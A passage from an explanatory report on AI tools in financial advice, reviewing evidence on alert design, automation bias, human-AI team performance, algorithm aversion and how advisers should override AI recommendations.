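One remedy is to sort flags by severity. A known need for money during the restricted period could interrupt the adviser before the report goes out, while a missing middle name could wait in a list. In medicine, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts* found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt. Studies of passive alerts also had positive results, but none was randomised. The same review warns against making alerts too restrictive, citing one that came close to blocking prescriptions and caused clinically important delays in treatment. An advice firm should therefore let an adviser with a good reason override even its most serious flags.

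Removing duplicates is probably the safest way to reduce the number of flags. A missing retirement date could set off separate warnings about the fact-find, the cashflow model and capacity for loss, but the adviser needs to ask only one question, so the software could group the warnings under it. The painkiller study suggests letting doctors "snooze" a repeated alert for about a year. In financial advice, a change in the facts should end the snooze early. If an adviser dismissed the flag for a missing retirement date when the client was buying a fund she could sell on any day, it should return when somebody proposes the five-year fund.

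It is riskier to let software decide which flags to hide based on the ones people have dismissed. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a model that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override, but some of the alerts it filtered out might have been important. Doctors also disagreed about which ones were safe to remove. If Colin dismissed every flag about retirement dates because he had no time to ring clients, a tool trained on his behaviour would stop showing them.

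None of these remedies helps with gaps that the software can't detect, so it should also display what it did not check. The invented client's screen might read: "No conflict found in charges or risk rating. Not checked: planned withdrawals (none recorded) and three scanned pages (unreadable)." The list should include only items that matter to the product, because advisers will ignore a long list as they ignore other warnings. If the product has a five-year restriction, planned withdrawals should come first.

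The evidence for such designs is still thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that single-site studies have shown only that severity tiers, compulsory reasons for overrides and machine-learned filtering are feasible. A firm will have to test its own version, and should limit both missed gaps and false alarms. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) recommends limiting both kinds of error in AI that warns investors about fraud, because people may learn to ignore a model that also warns about legitimate investments. An advice firm could require its tool to catch at least 85% of known gaps while raising no more than ten false alarms per hundred sound cases. The looser setting would only just pass. The stricter one would catch too few gaps to pass, unless the firm found that advisers acted on so many more of its flags that it protected more clients.

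## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Professionals often miss errors in AI output, even when they know enough to spot them. Most of the evidence is about doctors, and very little is about financial advisers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows bad output. Colin would make one if he recommended the five-year fund because the summary gave his client's planned retirement age as 67, although a note he could open gave it as 63. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. Colin would make one if the summary left out the note and he didn't ask the client about her plans.

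### Tests on doctors and law students

In the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The other half saw recommendations with errors planted in them for three of the six cases and scored 73.3%.

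After statistical adjustment, the gap between the two groups averaged 14 points over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the AI. The study's counts imply that the AI by itself was right 87.5% of the time.

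In 48 cases the doctor began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%), so they were not simply deferring to the AI. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and questions with plausible sources may also have been harder. Still, the difference suggests that source links in a client summary could lead an adviser to drop a correct belief.

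Checking a draft report is closer to the task Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors. The doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The errors were false statements or potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

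In law, whether AI added invented material to the finished work depended on the tool. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students did six legal tasks, some with a tool that looked up legal sources, some with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and some without AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), productivity rose by 38–140% on five of the tasks. Work done with the lookup tool contained invented material about as often as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced more, and the students did not remove all of it.

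Not every study finds a serious problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own jobs. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had an AI's assessment and those who didn't, which suggests that the doctors who had the assessment weren't copying it.

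Those results suggest that an experienced adviser is unlikely to approve an absurd recommendation. They give less reason to expect the adviser to notice a plausible recommendation with a fact missing, like some of the drafts that doctors saw in Biro's study.

### Why people miss errors

Long before language models, psychologists used simulated cockpits to study whether people notice a computer's mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report on work with Kathleen Mosier for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

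The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

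Skitka also found that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it matters in financial advice, where the law leaves all the responsibility with humans.

The simplest explanation for such errors is that people want to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check independently. Omissions from client summaries are especially hard to check for.

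Checking seems even less worthwhile when errors are rare. If one summary in ten leaves out something important, and Ruth spends her usual forty minutes on each client's notes, she finds one omission for every 6 hours 40 minutes of reading, on average. With a better tool that leaves something out of one summary in fifty, she finds one for every 33 hours or so. Each omission would harm the client as much as before, but most of Ruth's reading now seems wasted.

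People also learn to trust a tool that starts well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced readers, accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. An advice firm could create the same false confidence by first trying a summary tool on short, tidy files.

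*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers marked work that already carried a score of five out of ten. Some of the work deserved eight, and a checklist showed why. The teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the five came from an AI than if they thought a colleague had given it. Anchoring, the pull of a starting figure on a later judgement, can't explain that difference alone, since both groups saw the same number. The teachers seem to have read harshness as a sign of competence, because the AI label made no difference when the work deserved only two and five was too generous.

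Advisers might similarly trust a cautious AI recommendation. That would be a mistake if the AI recommended a low-risk fund that the client couldn't sell for five years.

The findings on workload are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments, whether or not they were hurried, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. But those experts always had the image in front of them, whereas a rushed adviser may never open the evidence, so Colin's thirty cases a day still matter.

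A fluent answer can also make people more confident. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people reasoning questions, which they answered correctly 45.8% of the time without AI. According to gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, accuracy rose to 71.0% when the AI was right and fell to 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the AI raised confidence by 11.7 points, even with wrong answers. If the software settles an adviser's doubts, the adviser loses a reason to ring the client.

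### Better than the human, worse than the AI

Missed errors are only part of what an adviser contributes, and a firm also needs to know whether the adviser and the AI do better together than separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and made two comparisons:

- They compared people using AI with people working alone. People using AI did better, by 0.64 standard deviations on average.
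- They compared people using AI with whichever had done better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI. Here the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The second test is much harder to pass. The table shows how both results can be true. Its last two rows come from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their CVs. Some recruiters received an AI that was right about 75% of the time, and others received one that was right about 85% of the time. Collins (2024) calculated the recruiters' own percentages in *Human-AI collaboration*.

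| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Judging applicants, weaker AI | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Judging applicants, better AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% |

To beat the AI, a person has to overrule it mostly when it is wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists using the AI corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, so they scored higher than they had unaided. They still scored 4.9 points below the AI alone. They were right in 31 cases that it got wrong but wrong in 67 that it got right, a net loss of 36 cases out of 736. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and never adopted the right one.

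Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, as with the birds. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options than on tasks that involved creating something, which may favour using AI to draft a report over using it to choose a fund.

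Dell'Acqua explains the recruiters' results by arguing that a good AI gives people less reason to pay attention. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often. His main finding, that the weaker AI led to better decisions, is fragile. The two groups were only a point apart in how often they decided correctly, and the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that also included the recruiters' confidence. Collins suspects the finding would not replicate, and points out that the obvious way to use an AI that is 85% accurate on this task is to let it decide.

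This result is a poor reason to buy a worse tool. Suppose one summary tool leaves out an important fact in 100 of 1,000 cases and alert advisers catch 60 of those omissions, so 40 clients are exposed. A better tool leaves out a fact in only 20 cases, but advisers have stopped looking and catch 2, so 18 clients are exposed even though an adviser signed each report. The catch rates are invented, but they show that clients can be safer overall even when advisers barely check.

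The pattern also holds for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, although this is a correlation. Medical trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) show a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

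These findings don't justify removing the adviser. Nearly all these experiments gave the person and the AI the same material and a question with a known answer. A financial adviser can get information the AI doesn't have, for example by asking the client when she plans to retire. An adviser who does this is more like the bird experts, while one who sees only the summary gives up that advantage.

### When people trust AI too little

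The dermatologists' 61 uncorrected answers are examples of the opposite problem, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named *algorithm aversion* in 2015 after finding that people wrongly avoid algorithms once they have seen them make mistakes. In 2018 the three reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. Dell'Acqua cites both studies among the evidence that people override good algorithmic advice in favour of their own judgement.

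Pride can have the same effect. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors first wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills, often including digital ones. They then assessed an aggressive valuation by a client's management, with advice from a specialist whose conclusion was always the same but whose reliance on AI varied. Auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice that came from AI, according to Gies College of Business (2026). An experienced adviser who feels threatened by new software might dismiss a correct flag for the same reason.

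What people say about AI is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. A trainee in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German general practice trainees, said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." The Greek teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but still deferred to its harsh marks. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, in which participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more closely than a professional's. Yet when they could choose an adviser, most chose the professional.

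Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend largely on which of its mistakes they can see. Advisers see when a tool raises a false flag but not when it omits something, so the same adviser could come to ignore the firm's flags and believe its summaries. No experiment cited here has tested flags and summaries together.

### Do experience, training or warnings help?

Wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, though less than they misled beginners. The most experienced group was right about 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement, which improved their results with the weaker AI and harmed them with the better one. Knowing about technology may offer no protection, since the Greek teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were younger, more educated and more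 confident with technology.

The doctors in Pakistan still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not test whether the course reduced the bias. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, compared several approaches. Students whose training explained errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not change how many unannounced events they missed. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member to help monitor.

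Training advisers to question the statements in a summary may therefore do little to help them notice omissions, and a second signature may add less than it appears to. The finding comes from students in a simulator, not pension specialists, but it is a reason to test such measures before relying on them.

Warnings about a particular case look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A traffic light also depends on the other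 models detecting the error, which they would not do if detecting it required an old note they were never given.

Reminding people that they are accountable does not reliably make them careful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered confirming signals that had not been there. An adviser who writes up a file a week later could make the same honest mistake and record a check that never happened.

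### Does using AI erode unaided skill?

An adviser who doesn't practise a skill can lose it or never acquire it. Paraplanners learn what matters in a client's history by reading many histories. Today's senior advisers can notice that a summary has no retirement date partly because they spent years reading files without software. A trainee who has only read summaries may not know what a complete one should contain.

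This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish what happens to learning or skills over time. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, predicts that auditors who automate work with generative AI will be less motivated and judge a later task less well, but it proposes two experiments and has no results yet. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with deskilling and complacency, and found that firms were prepared to limit how staff use the tools and to give early-career auditors extra training. Their study shows that firms take the risk seriously, but it does not measure how large the risk is.

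There is a similar concern in medicine. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats deskilling as a gradual, long-term risk, because physicians who rely heavily on decision support get less practice. A financial advice firm could easily miss a similar decline in its advisers' skills, since their work would look as good as ever until the software failed or a client's situation was unusual.

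### How much of this comes from financial advisers?

There appears to be no published experiment in which practising advisers review AI-assisted recommendations with known errors, so nobody can say what share of the errors they would catch.

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes the nearest study of advisers, in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models each recommended portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The advisers never checked the models' work, so the study does not show whether they would notice errors in it. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) did find that unaided advisers have biases of their own, with the advisers strongly projecting their own portfolios onto their clients.

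Other financial experiments tested the people who receive advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 400 South Korean employees an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for a hypothetical pension. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the participants' final portfolios, and adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Clients are therefore unlikely to be a dependable check on errors that an adviser misses.

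The adviser's involvement may even make the client less wary. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to study how clients respond to investment advice from an AI alone or an AI and a human together. They found that human involvement helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. Advice can have that appeal whether or not the adviser has read the file.

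## When should an adviser override the AI, and do overrides help?

An adviser should override the AI when they have relevant information that it lacks. Suppose the software flags the five-year fund because of an old note that the client may stop work at 63. If the client told Ruth, her adviser, last week that she will work until 67 and has given up the building project, Ruth is right to dismiss the flag. But if Ruth dismisses it because she always recommends this fund, or because her fee depends on the sale, the client loses a warning she needed.

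Researchers have studied how people override algorithms in hiring, bail, child protection and lending. Overrides tended to help when people had better information than the algorithm and used it well. Otherwise, overrides often made decisions worse.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | For the invented client | If the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a flag | The software warns that she may need money before 66, and the adviser lets the purchase go ahead | Her money is tied up despite a warning |
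| Rejecting a recommendation | The AI drafts a move into the five-year fund, and the adviser recommends one she can sell on any day | She misses a better plan |
| Correcting a summary | The summary gives her retirement age as 67, and the adviser changes it to 63 | A false fact enters her record, and later tools rely on it |
| Stopping a case the AI passed | The software raises no flag, but the adviser holds the report back and rings her | She waits a few days, and the adviser loses some time |

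An adviser may reject a recommendation even when the AI hasn't made a mistake. For example, two funds can both suit the client, and the adviser may prefer the one the AI didn't recommend.

Advisers stop a case on their own initiative, and a firm can easily overlook this kind of override. The software can log the click when an adviser dismisses a flag, but it may have no record of an adviser who holds back an unflagged report and picks up the phone.

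### Why the share of correct overrides can mislead

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the tool's looser setting raised 160 flags. Suppose advisers dismiss 100 of them, of which 80 are false alarms and 20 are real gaps.

| | Real gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the adviser acts | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Flagged, and the adviser dismisses it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Never flagged | 12 | 828 | 840 |
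| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The advisers are right in 80% of their dismissals, but 32 of the 80 real gaps (40%) are still missed, 20 because an adviser dismissed the flag and 12 because the tool never raised one.

The 80% figure also counts every dismissal equally. At the earlier costs of £50 for a false alarm and £5,400 for a missed gap, the 80 correct dismissals save £4,000, while the 20 wrong ones cost clients £108,000. Dismissals would have to be right more than 99% of the time to break even.

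An adviser can score well without reading any of the flags. At the more careful firm, which had only 20 real gaps, the same tool raised 17 correct flags and 98 false alarms. Advisers who dismissed all 115 flags unread would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 20 gaps.

Overriding the AI on unflagged cases can be acceptable even if most of the overrides are wrong. Suppose advisers at the firm with 80 gaps hold back 15 of the 840 unflagged cases because something seems odd, and find a real gap in six. They are wrong 60% of the time, but the nine wasted checks cost £450 and the six correct ones save clients £32,400.

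### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant and hired a lower-rated one from the same pool. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

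Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, was associated with 6–7% less time in the job. This mattered to the firms because the typical recruit stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. These managers' recruits produced no more per hour, so there was no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

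If the managers had known something the test missed, the applicants they chose should have stayed longer than those they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could compare the two groups because firms sometimes hired the passed-over applicants in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows, but that difference could be due to chance.

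The study was not an experiment. It also had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

Judges deciding on bail did no better on average than an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city. The algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

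A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient, so her overrides alone don't show how skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

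The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges, and for similar defendants, so their override rate would not have identified them. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. An adviser could similarly react to one painful complaint by spending the next month rejecting restricted funds for clients they suit.

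These judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Their position was closer to Colin's than to Ruth's, so the study may underestimate what an adviser can add by asking the client a question.

### Where people knew more than the algorithm

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better access to the facts. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to see whether the errors had misled workers.

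Workers often did not follow scores that were wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

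Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation when the system displayed a very high risk score. Even so, they investigated only 66% of these cases, and only 57% of those in which the very high score was a mistake. They were less successful at spotting overestimates lower on the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could consult the call and the county's own records, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. The study used past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. Still, an advice firm can arrange both conditions by giving advisers access to the client's notes and teaching trainees to read files unaided.

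A randomised trial with lenders found a smaller benefit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 lenders on a platform that gives companies credit scores and suggested credit limits for their business customers. A random half received a slider for adjusting the suggested limit. Compared with the other half, their credit risk improved among very obscure private companies, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for better-known companies.

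When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. A lender may accept that trade-off, but an adviser who makes it wins business at the client's expense, which the suitability rules don't allow.

It is also unclear whether private knowledge explains the improvement. A critique, *Technology is changing lending*, points out that lenders made their additional adjustments mostly for newer customers, whom they had had less time to learn about.

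### Newer evidence from lending and advice

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer made the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about half an hour. The researchers estimated the profit on about 18,500 loans under the officers' terms and under the AI's.

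The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent because a small number of their decisions went very badly. A few expensive mistakes also outweighed many correct decisions in the 100 dismissals. The comparison is rough because it relies on assumptions about what borrowers would have done on the AI's terms and covers only loans that officers approved, 61% of which the AI had recommended refusing.

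Officers added more value when their written comments contained facts from outside the AI's data. One officer wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." A model that treated any pending lawsuit as a bad sign could easily misjudge this borrower. Officers added less value when the borrower also had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officers knew poorly, because they had more to weigh up and little outside knowledge to contribute.

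*The Power of Disagreement*, another field experiment on lending, found that people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators did well when they disagreed because the algorithm's stated reasons seemed to conflict, and badly when they disagreed too often. Showing them the reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. An adviser can therefore sometimes justify an override without new facts, by finding that the AI misused the ones it had.

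In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, the experiment closest to financial advice, 27 bankers at a German savings bank each gave investment recommendations on ten personal loans. They saw an AI's risk rating and had the final say. They departed from the recommendation implied by the AI's model in 30% of cases, and their accuracy was about three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The bankers had only the seven facts about each loan that the AI had already used, and they could not speak to the borrower.

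### Commission, targets, blame and belief

An adviser may know the right facts and still have a reason to ignore them. The UK banned commission on investment advice in 2013, but an adviser who is paid only if the client goes ahead has a similar incentive to make the sale. If the fee were 2% of the amount invested, the invented client's £150,000 would bring in £3,000. Dismissing a flag lets a sale proceed and stopping an unflagged case puts one at risk, so a self-interested adviser would dismiss too many flags and stop too few cases.

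Targets and personal ties affected decisions at the Chinese lender. The company displayed officers' progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and officers who were behind their colleagues in approving loans made less profitable decisions. So did officers who came from the same home town as the borrower, and those deciding in the last working hour on a Friday. None of these effects was huge, ranging from 9% to 16% of a standard deviation.

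In July 2024, the company began explicitly taking loan defaults into account when it assessed officers. After that, home-town ties and Friday afternoons harmed officers' decisions less, though the pressure of lagging behind colleagues did not ease. Difficult cases and fatigue harmed decisions more than before, perhaps because officers had to think harder under the new policy but had no more time. An advice firm that starts judging advisers on quality should probably reduce their caseload too.

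*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised study of car loans, compared an algorithm with human underwriters but did not test letting people override the algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than the underwriters' loans. The gap was wider at lending thresholds where staff were more likely to have a conflict of interest.

Fear of blame usually pushes people towards agreeing with the AI. If Ruth follows a recommendation that turns out badly, she can blame the software, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is plainly hers. Albright studied bail judges who began receiving algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that the recommendations reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains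 that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the algorithm's prediction was the same.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when public scrutiny was greater, but misconduct changed little. Similarly, an adviser who fears criticism may obey every AI flag and deny clients suitable investments.

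Sincere mistakes are harder to deal with. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) compared the personal portfolios of 3,276 Canadian advisers with those of their 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' own funds cost an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid, which suggests that they didn't recommend expensive funds only for the commission. They also used their own money to buy funds that had recently done well. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they should have for the risks they took.

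The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, which suggests they didn't hold these funds only to impress clients. Self-interest still played some part. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves.

Habit seems to matter as well. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios whatever their attitude to risk or stage of life. An adviser with this habit might dismiss the flag on the five-year fund for every client, believing each time that the software was too cautious. Neither banning commission nor having advisers declare conflicts of interest on a form would change that.

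### An override procedure

A firm can't remove all these motives, but it can make overrides depend more on evidence. A workable procedure would have five parts.

1. **The adviser gives a specific reason.** It should name the fact that the AI lacked or the mistake it made. "Client is comfortable" does neither. To avoid making agreement the easy option, the firm should also ask for a reason when an adviser accepts a high-risk recommendation.
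2. **The adviser records the evidence.** For the invented client, the entry might read: "Flag dismissed. Client said by phone on 3 March that she will work until 67 and has dropped the home adaptation. Recording saved, confirmed by email." A colleague could check this in a few minutes.
3. **A second person reviews high-risk dismissals.** These would include cases where the client ties up much of her money or gives up a guarantee for good. The reviewer should look at the evidence, because a second signature alone may add little, as Skitka's experiment suggested. If 20 of the 100 dismissals qualified and each review took half an hour, the firm would spend ten hours per 1,000 recommendations. Stopping a case shouldn't need approval, because an unnecessary delay is easy to put right.
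4. **The firm protects advisers who make justified overrides.** It should judge them on what they knew at the time. If Ruth holds up a sale to ask about retirement and the client has no plans to retire, the call was still sensible. The firm shouldn't count the delay against Ruth's targets, and if she loses the fee, it should consider making up the difference.
5. **Advisers find out what happened.** The firm could ask clients six months later whether the facts behind an override had changed, and have another adviser re-examine a sample of dismissed flags.

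US lenders have tracked overrides of credit scores for decades. They commonly distinguish low-side overrides, in which staff approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, in which they refuse one who scored above it. In a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told them to review reports on how overrides performed and warned that excessive overrides could undermine a scoring model (OCC, 1997). Banks were to set out in writing when staff could reject a score, according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, still tells its examiners to expect managers to review how overrides perform (FDIC, 2024).

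Advice firms could copy the written policy and the regular reports, but they should be careful about treating frequent overrides as a bad sign. At the looser setting, 57.5% of the flags are false alarms, and a perfect adviser would dismiss all of them. A 10% cap on dismissals would force advisers to act on warnings they knew to be wrong. The lenders' concern about fairness applies better to advice. The American supervisor worried that staff who relied on subjective impressions might unintentionally break fair-lending rules, and advisers might likewise dismiss flags more readily for clients who sound confident.

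Advice firms also learn about their mistakes more slowly than lenders do. A lender can compare defaults on its low-side overrides with defaults on ordinary loans, often within a year or two. If the invented client's adviser rejected the fund, nobody would know for certain how it would have served her. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. They worked around it by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges, which few advice firms could imitate.

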